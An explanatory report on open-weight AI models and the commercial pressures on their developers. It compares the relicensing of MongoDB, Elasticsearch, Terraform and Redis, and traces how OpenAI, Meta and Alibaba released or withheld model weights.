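# Open-weight AI models and the pressure to make money from them

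## What does a developer give away when it releases a model's weights?

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to the models behind ChatGPT and Claude but keep the parameters private. Meta, Alibaba, Google, DeepSeek and many smaller developers have published open-weight models, and OpenAI occasionally has too. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, held more than three million public models at the start of December 2026, according to *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

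Some of these developers later kept their best new models private, attached stricter conditions to them, or began to charge for something related to them. Some open-source software companies had done much the same some years earlier. Other AI developers have become more open, and a few have moved in both directions. To judge whether open projects drift toward commerce, and how that would affect models already on other people's computers, one has to know what a developer gives away in a release and what it keeps.

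### Weights and the machines that run them

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. The developer sets the weights through training, which means feeding the program enormous quantities of text and adjusting the weights a little at a time to improve the output. Running the finished model is called inference. The program combines a user's text with the weights and produces new text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

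Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is one of the largest open-weight models. It has 2.8 trillion weights, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. Moonshot compresses them to about four and a half bits each on average, but the file is still 1.56 terabytes, according to the chip maker AMD (2026).

Memory is a bigger obstacle than disk space. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, because most of its layers consist of 896 "experts" and each token passes through 16 of them. But different tokens need different experts, so all of them have to be in the fast memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) at once. AMD got K3 running on eight of its MI355X chips, which have 288 gibibytes of memory each. The weights took up about 191 gibibytes on each chip, and AMD estimates that a million-token input would bring the total to about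 205. AMD checked the system on 1,319 school mathematics problems but made no claims about speed. For a real service, Moonshot recommends clusters of 64 or more processors, according to Northflank, a cloud company that sells this kind of hosting.

Most open models are far easier to run than K3, so more people can use their weights. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, from August 2026, has 27 billion weights, and *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists its file at 51.8 gibibytes, or 28.8 in a compressed version. One of AMD's chips could hold five copies of it. Meta's Muse Spark Open, from October 2026, is in between. It needs a terabyte of memory, as Bell (2026) reported in *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs*.

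Someone who has the weights and the hardware to run them can also change the model. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language, and it requires the weights but not the original training data. An organisation using methods that need less computing power can adapt a general model to a special task in hours on one high-end GPU, according to AI Central's *What "Open-Weight AI" Means*, though that can hardly be true of a model as large as K3. Developers have made more than 170,000 of these adapted models, called derivatives, from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to ifeng.

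People who don't run a model themselves can pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and sells access through an API. An API is an interface that lets a customer's software send text and get an answer back, usually for a price per token. The developer of a closed model decides who can host it, and often there is only one host. If the licence permits, any company with the hardware can host an open-weight model, so the developer ends up as one seller among several.

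The difference between open weights and API access matters most when a developer withdraws a model. In June 2026 Anthropic retired two Claude models from its API, and every application that relied on them had to switch to another model or stop working. AI Central points out that an organisation with its own copy of an open-weight model faces no such deadline.

### Who pays for what

Training is expensive and happens once per model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of leading models at hundreds of millions of dollars. Exact figures are hard to find, partly because it is unclear whether to count only the final training run or also the research and experiments that come before it. Press reports gave $4.6 million as the cost of training an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking. The company's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that the number was not official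 and that a major part of the cost "is research and experiments", as Lv (2025) reported in *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*.

Copying a model's weights costs almost nothing, but running the model costs money for every token because each one takes computing time. SemiAnalysis' *Cheapest GPU for Kimi K3* measured the cost of running K3 on five types of GPU at between $0.08 and $0.26 per million tokens. Moonshot's own API charges $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, prices that *The Reaction of Financial Markets* (2026) contrasts with the discount pricing of DeepSeek's earlier R1 model. The comparison between cost and price is inexact because SemiAnalysis measured only agentic coding at one speed, and a real service also has to pay for idle machines, staff and past research. Still, there is clearly some gap between the cost of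 running K3 and Moonshot's price.

That room is what pays for training. An economics paper, *The Reverse Big Push* (2026), writes the condition down for a developer that sells access to its model. Let F be the one-off cost of training, c the cost of serving one unit of use, p the price of that unit, and U the total use over the model's lifetime. Training pays for itself if

(p − c) × U ≥ F.

If training costs $300 million and the developer clears $2 on every million tokens, it has to sell 150 trillion tokens to break even. If it clears only 20 cents, it has to sell ten times as many.

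Releasing the weights doesn't change F, but it puts downward pressure on p. A rival host also pays c, but it has no training bill to recover, so it can profit at prices that would never repay the developer. If competition pushes p all the way down to c, the left side of the condition is zero however popular the model becomes. The price may not fall that far, because the developer may run its model more cheaply than others do, customers may prefer to buy from the source, and a licence can keep rival hosts out. Still, competition from hosts with no training bill is the basic commercial problem with open weights, and most of the changes that people complain about are attempts to get around it.

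### What stays behind

A developer that releases a model's weights gives away the trained model but usually keeps the code and data needed to make another, so many people object when companies call such releases "open source". In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published a definition for AI. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". This description must list all the public data and where to find it, list any data available from third parties, whether free or for a fee, and fully describe any data the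 developer cannot share.

The definition doesn't require developers to release the training data itself, and critics have attacked it for that. The security researcher Bruce Schneier calls it "terrible" in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*. He argues that training data is a neural network's equivalent of source code, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Initiative answers, in *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, that people who modify trained models don't generally go back to the data, and that the law often forbids sharing it. A rule that required all the data would exclude medical AI, for example.

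Both sides have a point, because they have different modifications in mind. Fine-tuning requires only the weights, but removing a suspect source, checking for copyrighted books or training a successor from scratch requires the training data, or at least a very good description of it.

In practice the leading open models do not meet even the weaker standard. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a review by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, covers sixteen notable open releases as of August 2026. None included the data recipe that the Initiative's definition requires. K3's model card is a fair example of this. It describes the architecture in detail and gives scores on dozens of benchmarks, but has no section on training data.

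The sixteen notable releases are only part of the field. Mozilla also mentions a Swiss public consortium that published the weights, data and training code of its national model. When the Initiative tried out its definition, volunteers found that the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo and EleutherAI's Pythia, among others, met it, while Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The models that meet it have mostly come from non-profit and research groups and have performed worse than the best models, though that may be changing. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents its models as open source, reports that one of them beat four leading open-weight models on two benchmarks and came second on eight more.

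### Licences, from permissive to closed

A model's licence sets what people may do with the weights, but it doesn't determine what else the developer releases. In *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, the Open Source Initiative counted that half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla report have a licence the Initiative has approved for software. Those licences don't make the models open-source AI, because people would still lack any data and code the developer hasn't released.

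*Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found 765 different licence labels on AI models, datasets and code, 495 of which matched no recognised licence. Most of the licences that matter fall into a few levels, ranked by how much they allow.

| Licence type | What a downloader may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | Nearly anything, including selling the model or a service based on it | MIT, Apache 2.0; Qwen3.8-27B |
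| Copyleft | The same, but modified versions must go out under the same terms | GPL |
| Responsible-use | Use and modify the model, except for a list of harmful purposes | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Source-available | Use the model within limits that the company sets, often commercial ones | Llama 3.1; the largest Qwen3.8 model |
| Non-commercial | Use it, but not for business | Creative Commons BY-NC |
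| Closed | No download; access only through the developer's app or API | Claude, GPT-5 |

*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) notes that experts have not agreed where "open-weight" ends and "source-available" begins. Llama 3.1 is a borderline case because its licence allows broad use but sets naming conditions and requires very large platforms to ask for separate permission.

Permissive licences are the most common. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. They found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences with rules about use. Download counts probably favour small models that run on ordinary machines, so the permissive share may well be lower among the largest models, whose developers have more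 money to recover.

It is also unclear how much legal force these licences have. Most open-source licences grant permissions under copyright, which generally requires a human author. Nobody has settled whether weights produced by a training program qualify. If they don't, the licence may have nothing to grant, and a developer that wants to restrict use would have to rely on contract law. The Open Source Initiative avoids the question by requiring approved "terms" for parameters but approved "licenses" for code.

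### Three meanings of "going commercial"

People who say that an open AI developer has gone commercial may have any of three changes in mind.

The most visible approach is to publish the weights of some models and keep those of their successors private. *How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the software industry analyst firm RedMonk, gives OpenAI as the standard case. OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019, withheld those of GPT-3 in 2020, and returned to open weights with gpt-oss in 2025. Meta followed its open-weight Llama models with the closed Muse Spark in April 2026, then released Muse Spark Open six months later.

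A developer can also keep publishing weights but under a stricter licence, which software developers call relicensing. Moonshot did this between K2 and K3. Alibaba loosened its terms for part of its Qwen3.8 line. After keeping the line closed, it put the 27-billion-weight model under Apache 2.0, but it gave the largest version a licence that restricts commercial use.

A developer can also keep the model free and sell something alongside it. Moonshot sells access to K3 through its API. IBM, which publishes the Granite models, sells consulting and software, and NVIDIA, which publishes Nemotron, sells the chips that models run on. RedMonk calls open weights "a tactic, not a business model". "Going commercial" is a slightly odd name for this approach, since developers often gave the model away to help sell the other product.

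None of the three, by itself, takes back weights that are already public. People who had downloaded Llama kept their copies when Muse Spark arrived, and K3's licence applies only to K3, so someone who downloaded K2 still has it on K2's terms. A website can delete its copy of a model, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that nobody can recall the copies others have saved. Users of the older model stop getting new versions, and without the training data and code they would have a hard time making one themselves.

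## What happened when open-source software companies needed revenue?

Software companies ran into the problem of free copies several years before AI developers did. Typically, a young company writes a database or some other tool and publishes the code under an open-source licence. Programmers try it because it is free, and some of their employers later pay the company for support or for a hosted version. Once the tool is popular, a large cloud provider starts to sell a hosted version too. The provider didn't pay to develop the tool, and it already has the customers. The company then releases its next version under a licence that forbids this kind of resale. Sometimes the provider or a group of users responds by creating a fork, a separate project that continues from the last open version under a new name.

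Foster (2024), in *The New Dynamics of Open Source*, counted about 18 projects that companies had moved from open-source licences to stricter ones since 2018. Only a few of these changes led to forks that lasted. In two of the four best-documented cases, the company later offered an open-source licence again.

| Product | Licence change | Fork | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB, a database | October 2018: AGPL to SSPL | None | Still SSPL in August 2026 |
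| Elasticsearch, a search engine | Early 2021: Apache 2.0 to SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch, April 2021 | Elastic added the AGPL as an option in August 2024 |
| Terraform, a tool for setting up servers | August 2023: MPL 2.0 to Business Source License | OpenTofu, September 2023 | Still under the Business Source License; IBM bought the owner, HashiCorp, in February 2025 |
| Redis, an in-memory data store | March 2024: BSD to SSPL or Redis's own licence | Valkey, March 2024 | Redis added the AGPL as an option in May 2025 |

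### Four companies and their reasons

Until October 2018, MongoDB released its database under the AGPL, a copyleft licence that requires a company to publish its modifications if it offers a modified version to the public as a service. But the AGPL doesn't stop a cloud provider from selling the program unmodified. MongoDB replaced it with its own Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who offers the database as a service to publish the code for the whole service. MongoDB's *Server Side Public License FAQ* lists management, monitoring, backup and storage software as part of the service. Few cloud providers would publish all this, so in practice the SSPL comes close to a ban on reselling the database without a commercial licence. The Open Source Initiative has not approved the SSPL.

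MongoDB (2018) said that it had spent about $300 million on research and development over a decade, and that cloud vendors were capturing the value of open-source projects while giving little back. After it changed its license, users could keep using earlier versions under the AGPL, but all later releases, including fixes to those versions, were under the SSPL.

In April 2018 Elastic promised never to change the licence on the open parts of Elasticsearch. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, which was selling a hosted version of Elasticsearch, quoted that promise in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. In January 2021 Elastic announced that from version 7.11 those parts would be available only under the SSPL or the company's own Elastic License. AWS replied the following week that it would develop its own fork of version 7.10, which it launched as OpenSearch that April. Elastic added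 the AGPL as a third option in 2024. It said that the 2021 change had been painful but had worked, because Amazon was now committed to its fork and customers no longer confused the two products.

HashiCorp moved Terraform to the Business Source License in August 2023, complaining of vendors who used its open-source work for their own commercial goals "without providing material contributions back". The new terms allow almost any use except in a product that competes with HashiCorp's paid ones, and many users found that boundary worryingly vague. Nearly 100 companies signed a protest manifesto within two weeks, according to *HashiCorp, Terraform, and OpenTF* (Edge, 2023). The signers asked, among other things, what would happen to a user's product if HashiCorp later moved into the same market. Under the version of the licence that HashiCorp updated in October 2023, a product that doesn't compete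 when it first comes out can't become a competitor merely because HashiCorp adds features. By then the protesters had started OpenTofu under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software projects.

The law firm Goodwin (2024) traces Redis's first change of terms to 2018, when the company restricted the licence on its add-on modules. Redis said that year that its core program would always stay under BSD, a permissive licence. It tightened the module terms again in 2022 but left the core under BSD. On 20 March 2024 it moved the core to restricted licences as well, and Valkey launched eight days later.

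All four companies complained in some form that others were profiting from their work without contributing. The evidence supports Elastic's complaint better than Redis's. Foster counted commits (individual changes to the code) and identified who employed the contributors. In the year before Elastic changed its licence, the three most active outsiders wrote less than 1% of the new lines in Elasticsearch. AWS pointed to nine changes it had submitted, and to more than 230 contributions in 2020 to Lucene, the search library underneath Elasticsearch. By contrast, in the year before Redis changed its licence, twelve outsiders, including staff of Amazon, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Ericsson, made 54% of the commits to Redis, while six Redis employees made 28%. Redis's employees did add 80% of the new lines, though a few very large changes inflated that figure.

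Foster and Matt Germonprez returned to the Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis cases in *Freeriding and Rebellion* (2026), where they argue that accusations of free-riding become the justification for changing a project's rules unilaterally. AWS made a similar argument about Elastic in 2021. It accepted that Elastic had a right to change its licence, but said Elastic wanted a bigger business and should take responsibility for the decision.

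### Who has the right to change a licence

A company can change a program's licence only if it holds enough rights to all of the code. If its own employees wrote everything, it owns the copyright and can license the next version however it likes. In *Percona Statement on MongoDB Community Server License Change*, Zaitsev (2018) acknowledged that MongoDB had this right but criticised it for making the change effective immediately.

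When outsiders have written some of the code, companies usually rely on a contributor licence agreement, which contributors must sign before the company accepts their work. HashiCorp's agreement gives the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to copy, sublicense and distribute contributions. Edge explains that this lets HashiCorp set any terms it wants on them. The agreement's introduction used to say it was meant to keep HashiCorp's projects under free and open-source licences. HashiCorp later changed this to "source code-available licenses" but left the legal terms unchanged. The original introduction did not protect contributors who had relied on it.

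A permissive licence makes relicensing even easier, because anyone, including the original company, can build the code into a product with stricter terms as long as they keep the copyright notices.

Tens of thousands of people and companies own pieces of the Linux kernel, and no agreement gives anybody the right to relicense their work. Edge concludes that changing its licence is effectively impossible. Relicensing can be slow even when the new licence is also open. LLVM, a set of tools for building programming languages, has taken new contributions under the Apache licence since 2019 but is still finishing the move for its older code, according to Hall (2026), in *Eight Years Later, LLVM Puts Relicensing to Bed*.

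A foundation also offers some protection, depending on its type. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many servers, belongs to a part of the Linux Foundation and has contributor agreements. Edge thinks a licence change there is unlikely but conceivable, because the foundation is a trade association. A charity would find it harder because its charter commits it to the public benefit, while an ordinary company "will not meet any legal resistance at all".

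Like an ordinary company, an AI developer can nearly always release its next model under different terms or keep it private without outsiders' permission, because it trains its models alone.

### Selling something alongside free code

Companies usually try other ways to earn money from open code before changing the licence. Many database companies started with open core, in which the basic program is open source and the company sells extra features for large organisations under a proprietary licence. Redis worked this way between 2022 and 2024, with a BSD core and restricted add-ons. Open core tempts a company to keep useful features out of the free part, because it can't charge for what it puts there. It also gives the company little protection if the free part is good enough for others to host and sell by itself.

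Dual licensing means offering the same code under two licences, one free and one paid. The free licence has to contain a condition that some businesses will pay to avoid, so a permissive licence wouldn't work. MongoDB was already doing this before 2018. A company that modified the database and ran it as a public service could either publish its changes under the AGPL or pay for a commercial licence and keep them private. The SSPL kept this arrangement but made the free option much less attractive. MongoDB's *Software and Documentation* still offers the commercial licence.

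GitHub's *What's up with these new not-open source licenses?* describes open-core and dual-licence companies moving to terms aimed specifically at cloud providers. Some companies looked for protection in open-source licences instead. Grafana, which makes monitoring software, moved from Apache 2.0 to the AGPL, which the Open Source Initiative approves.

The Business Source License is a compromise that restricts use of the code temporarily. MariaDB, another database company, developed it in 2013. It lets anyone copy, modify and redistribute the code but not use it in production unless the owner grants an exception. HashiCorp's *Business Source License* (2023) grants an exception for all production use except in competing products. Each version changes to an open-source licence on a fixed date, which HashiCorp sets at four years after that version's publication, so a release from October 2023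 becomes open source in October 2027 and one from October 2026 in October 2030.

Competitors can therefore use everything, but only after four years. That is a serious handicap for infrastructure software, because old versions have known security holes. HashiCorp told competing vendors that they could no longer use its new security fixes. No Terraform release covered by this delay can become open source before August 2027. Some people have proposed a similar delay for AI models.

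### What the change did for revenue and for the projects

The companies expected stricter licences to bring in more money. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) tested this with the public accounts of MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, a data-streaming company that changed some of its licences in December 2018. RedMonk plotted revenue, market value and net income over time and marked the date of each licence change.

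Revenue kept growing at all four companies afterwards, but not noticeably faster than before. MongoDB's market value rose enormously and Elastic's rose moderately, while HashiCorp's fell. None of the four had made a profit yet.

That is weak evidence against relicensing, because the sample is tiny and nobody knows what would have happened under the old licences. If Amazon had been about to take Elastic's customers, steady growth might count as a success. Confluent's case is even less informative, because the company relicensed before going public and published no earlier accounts to compare against. RedMonk acknowledges most of these limits and discloses that three of the companies are its clients. The result does rule out a large, obvious jump in revenue, which would have made the decision easy to defend.

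There is better evidence on who does the work after a license change. Foster compared commits in the year before and the year after the change (six months after, for Redis), counting people who had made at least five or ten commits, depending on the project's size. Almost nothing changed at Elastic and HashiCorp, where few outsiders had contributed in the first place. Elastic's employees wrote 96% of new lines both before and after, and HashiCorp's wrote 93% before and 90% after. Redis lost its regular outside contributors. Twelve outsiders had made five or more commits in the year before the change, and none did in the six months after.

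Lumbard, Afzali and Link (2026), in *Before and After the Switch*, studied Terraform, MongoDB, Confluent's Schema Registry and Elastic's Kibana in a similar way. They found that the main outside contributors did not leave in large numbers. Activity stayed stable or fell slightly, and company employees made most of the commits both before and after the license change. They think relicensing may stall a community's growth. Together the two studies suggest that a company loses its outside contributors when it has many of them, and that most companies that relicense don't have many.

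The forks have done better than one might expect, given that a fork has to find its own maintainers. OpenSearch was at first nearly as dominated by one company as Elasticsearch. Its most active Amazon employees wrote 80% of the new lines in the first year, but their share had fallen to 63% in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux Foundation in September 2024. OpenTofu had 31 regular contributors from 11 organisations in its first year, none of whom had previously worked on Terraform. Foster (2026), in *Power Dynamics, Rug Pulls, and Other Corporate Impacts on OSS Sustainability*, counted 52 regular contributors to Valkey from 13 companies in its first year, including 22 who had already contributed to Redis.

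Commits show who is developing a program, not how many people use it, so Foster used stars and copies on GitHub, the site where most of this code is kept, as a rough measure of use. By that measure, some users had switched to the forks, especially OpenTofu and Valkey, but people still used the originals. OpenTofu had reached 9.8 million downloads, according to the IT magazine cloudmagazin (2026). The magazine also cites a survey in which 38% of Terraform users were evaluating OpenTofu or moving to it, but the survey came from Spacelift, whose employees wrote more than half of OpenTofu's code in its first year. IBM, which paid $6.4 billion for HashiCorp, was still adding features to Terraform in October 2026, as *Terraform advances infrastructure lifecycle management for the agentic era* (Chen, 2026) describes.

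### Projects that are not on the lists

These cases don't show that open projects generally turn commercial once they need money, because the lists include only projects that changed their licence. Foster's 18 cases would be 45% of the total if there were 40 company-owned open-source projects of similar size, but less than 1% if there were 2,000. None of these studies counted the projects that stayed open, so the rate of relicensing can't be calculated from them.

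The lists also miss companies that closed off part of a project without changing its licence. Perforce owns the server-management tool Puppet. It made Puppet's development and releases private, and users responded with a fork called OpenVox. Buoyant put the ready-to-use stable releases of Linkerd, a networking tool, behind a paywall and left the rest of the project open. Foster's talk groups both moves with relicensing.

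Lists of projects that closed can also make closing look more permanent than it is. Elastic and Redis are both on them, yet anyone can now use either program under an open-source licence. The record supports the claim that a project is at risk when one company controls it, that company depends on it for most of its revenue, and larger companies can sell the same thing. Linux seems quite safe because no single company controls it.

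### AI tools change hands

Open models depend on open-source software that runs, serves and tests them. The best-known tools have changed owners or had companies formed around them, but so far they have kept their open-source licences.

llama.cpp is a program for running language models on a person's own computer. The Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov started it in March 2023 to run Meta's LLaMA model on an ordinary processor instead of an expensive graphics card. Much of the trick was to store the weights at lower precision so that they fit in normal memory. That June Gerganov founded a company, ggml.ai, with money from the investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The company had no clear business model. In February 2026 Gerganov and the core team became employees of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, and announced that llama.cpp would stay under the permissive MIT licence.

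Lee, Li and Widder (2026), in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, examined 7,681 changes that the project accepted up to March 2026. Contributors working as individuals made about 65% of the changes in the earliest quarters and about 30% by 2026. Companies and the core team made up the difference. Hugging Face's engineers added code that converts models from the company's format and downloads them directly from its site. NVIDIA's share of the changes to the project's support for Vulkan, a shared standard for graphics chips, rose from almost nothing to about half, and at least one of those changes works only on NVIDIA hardware.

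Lee and colleagues call this "capture", which is a strong word for what they measured. They counted accepted changes, which show who does the work, and had to guess many contributors' employers from incomplete profiles. Anyone unhappy with Hugging Face could still fork the code. But they make a good point about incentives. Hugging Face earns its money mostly from paid, managed versions of its platform, so it gains more from being the place where people find models than from charging for llama.cpp. It therefore has little reason to relicense and a strong reason to make its own site the default.

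vLLM does a similar job for data centres, and many hosts use it to serve open models. It began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023 and is under Apache 2.0. The PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, took it on in 2025, and in January 2026 several of its creators launched a company, Inferact, to build a business around it. Because the foundation holds the project, Inferact is in a weaker position than HashiCorp was to change the terms for everyone. It doesn't need to, either, since Apache 2.0 already allows it to sell a closed product based on the open code.

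LMArena has been more thoroughly commercial. It started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a Berkeley research project in which visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. AI developers closely follow the resulting ranking. Its founders turned it into a venture-funded company in 2025, and it now sells evaluations to the developers whose models it ranks. The licence on its code matters much less than it does for llama.cpp, because a rival that copied the voting software would still need millions of people to vote.

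### Why a model is harder to fork

Developers who fork a program start with its complete source code. AWS started with Elasticsearch 7.10, and Valkey's developers started with Redis 7.2.4. People who had never contributed to Terraform could read its code, change it and release a new version. Contributors can also work in small pieces. In OpenTofu's first year, one contributor from Hangzhou Dianzi University made six commits that added about 890 lines, which required some skill and an ordinary computer.

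Someone who forks a model usually has only the weights. They can fine-tune the weights for a special purpose, but making the model more capable in general takes another large training run, in which many processors work on the same weights together, usually for weeks. Continuing from existing weights is cheaper than starting again, but volunteers can't replace the run with small improvements made in their spare time, and somebody has to pay for it before anyone knows how good the result will be.

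Most of the people behind the successful forks were paid employees rather than volunteers. Amazon paid for OpenSearch because it had a search service to sell, and Spacelift backed a fork of Terraform because its products relied on Terraform. Companies that sell access to open models have the same motive to support them, and some could afford to train new ones.

A host that paid to train an open-weight model further and published the improved weights would have the same problem as the original developer, because competitors could offer the model without having paid for the training. If the host kept the weights private, the improved model would be closed. The companies behind Valkey avoided this because each could contribute a few engineers and benefit from everyone else's work. Several hosts could in principle share the cost of a training run, but they would have to agree on a large sum in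 advance.

Users of a discontinued model can also switch to another one, which is easier than forking it. Earlier research that Lee and colleagues review found that models tend to change little after release, while the communities around them move on to newer ones. llama.cpp supports 104 families of models, so its users can often switch by downloading a different file, though they may need to adjust their prompts. Leaving Terraform takes more work, even though OpenTofu is a close copy. The financial company Fidelity had to migrate more than 50,000 files to OpenTofu, according to cloudmagazin. Most people who rely on open models are therefore protected against a developer closing its next one only as long as other developers keep releasing good ones.

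## Which AI developers have closed their models, and which have reopened them?

Most arguments about AI developers closing their models concern the same few companies. OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of some models but now keep their strongest ones private. Moonshot and DeepSeek publish the weights of even their strongest models. Mistral has switched between these two approaches, and Stability AI tightened its licence and then loosened it. None of the seven has given up open weights for good, although OpenAI went almost six years without publishing the weights of a language model.

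### OpenAI, from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI started as a non-profit in December 2015. Its founding announcement said it would work for the benefit of humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", encourage its researchers to publish papers and code, and share any patents with the world, but it did not promise to release every model. In January 2016, co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in an email that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. OpenAI published that email in 2024, during a dispute with Elon Musk over whether it had abandoned its mission. Its April 2018 charter had already said publicly that safety and security concerns would probably reduce what it published.

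In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of plausible text. It had trained the model in four sizes and released only the smallest, with 124 million weights. It said that people could use the larger ones to write misleading news articles, impersonate others or automate spam. It released the others later that year, with 355 million weights in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

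OpenAI used those nine months to collect evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible the model's text was, and the full version scored 6.91 out of 10, only slightly more than the 6.72 of the next size down. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's output, which OpenAI considered too low for the detector to be used alone. In November, the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained and published a copy of similar size using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, so withholding the original no longer did much to keep people from getting a similar model.

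People still disagree about whether OpenAI was being careful or preparing to sell its models when it held back the full GPT-2. In support of the safety explanation, OpenAI had announced the policy a year earlier, named the harms it was worried about, looked for them, and released everything when it didn't find them. The evidence for the commercial explanation is mostly timing. In March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need billions of dollars for computing. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. But OpenAI wasn't selling GPT-2, and it gave the full model away four months after Microsoft's investment, so the safety explanation fits GPT-2 better.

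Safety only partly explains why OpenAI kept GPT-3 closed. OpenAI described the model, which has 175 billion weights, in May 2020 and offered it the next month only through an API. It gave three reasons in its announcement: selling access would help pay for its research, few outsiders could run a model that big, and an API would let it cut off people who misused the model. In September 2020 it also gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to the underlying model, which did nothing to prevent misuse by the public.

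Later events also count against the safety explanation. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-3 mainly to prevent misuse, that reason should have weakened once others published similar models. In July 2022 BigScience, a large research collaboration, released its 176-billion-weight model, BLOOM, but OpenAI has never released GPT-3's weights. Caution may have played some part in the original decision, and few people could have run the model in 2020, but OpenAI had a product to protect by then.

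OpenAI did publish weights for some other kinds of model, such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. In January 2025, less than two weeks after DeepSeek published its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open models. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that a new approach wasn't its highest priority. In July, OpenAI postponed the release of its next open-weight language models to run more safety tests, because it couldn't take the weights back once they were out. It released the models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 5 August. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model, without publishing its weights.

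### Meta and the return from Muse Spark

Meta's first Llama model came out in February 2023. Researchers had to apply for the weights and promise not to use them commercially, but somebody leaked them online within about a week. That July Meta released Llama 2 to almost everybody, including businesses, though the largest companies had to ask for permission. By July 2024 Meta was publishing its strongest model, the 405-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1.

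Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a long defence of the policy the same day. He argued that Meta didn't sell access to models, so giving them away didn't undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He said open models would also keep Meta from having to build its products on a rival's platform, as it had to on Apple's phones. He also thought open models would be safer because more people could examine them.

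In an interview in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that Meta wouldn't release a model if its abilities changed so much that releasing it seemed irresponsible. In July 2025 he wrote that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was less of a change of principle than many people thought, but Meta's circumstances had changed. Llama 4, released in April 2025, had disappointed many developers, Meta never released the largest model of that generation, and it had hired Alexandr Wang to lead a new AI laboratory.

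Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from that laboratory, in April 2026 but did not release its weights. *The Base Layer Will Be Open*, an essay from the investment firm Heavybit, noted around then that Meta was promising open versions of the next generation, but argued that the Meta that opened its best models by default was "long gone".

Meta kept the promise on 15 October 2026. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion weights, of which it uses 42 billion for each token. People can download the weights from Hugging Face and three large cloud companies, and Meta named several hosts that were selling access on the first day. Meta gave the open version extra safety training and licensed it on what it calls "limited commercial terms". It presents the release as part of its belief that everyone should be free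 to run advanced models, including at home.

It also says that Meta wants "everyone to have access to the best models", which is hard to reconcile with Meta's launch three days earlier of Muse Wonder, its strongest model, without weights. Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, described Meta as having "one model to sell and one to give away". The trade newspaper DIGITIMES headlined its report *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026).

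Meta reversed its decision to publish nothing new, but it has not returned to its 2024 policy of giving away its best model. Muse Spark Open is still a very large and capable release, and someone who wants to run a model at home may not care that Meta has a better one.

### Alibaba's Max models

Many news stories get the history of Alibaba's models wrong. When Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 and kept its weights private, the summary above Stan (2026), *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, said that this was unlike earlier Qwen flagships. But only one earlier model in Max, Alibaba's line of top models, had open weights.

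Alibaba published its first open weights, for Qwen-7B, in August 2023. By spring 2024 the Qwen team had open models with 0.5 to 110 billion weights. It then announced a larger model, Qwen-Max-0428, which people could use only through a demonstration page, an app and an API. Qwen-Max-0428 scored 1186 on Chatbot Arena, slightly higher than the best open Qwen model at 1172. With that gap, voters would prefer the closed model in about 52% of direct comparisons.

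The two Max generations of 2025 were also closed. When Qwen2.5-Max launched in January, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that it was closed while the other Qwen models were open, and a week later Alibaba (2025) called it "proprietary". Qwen3-Max followed in September, first as a preview. Open Source For You's *Alibaba’s Qwen3-Max Hits 1 Trillion Parameters But Drops Open Source Access* (2025) called the closed release a departure from the team's tradition, though Alibaba had been releasing closed models for more than a year.

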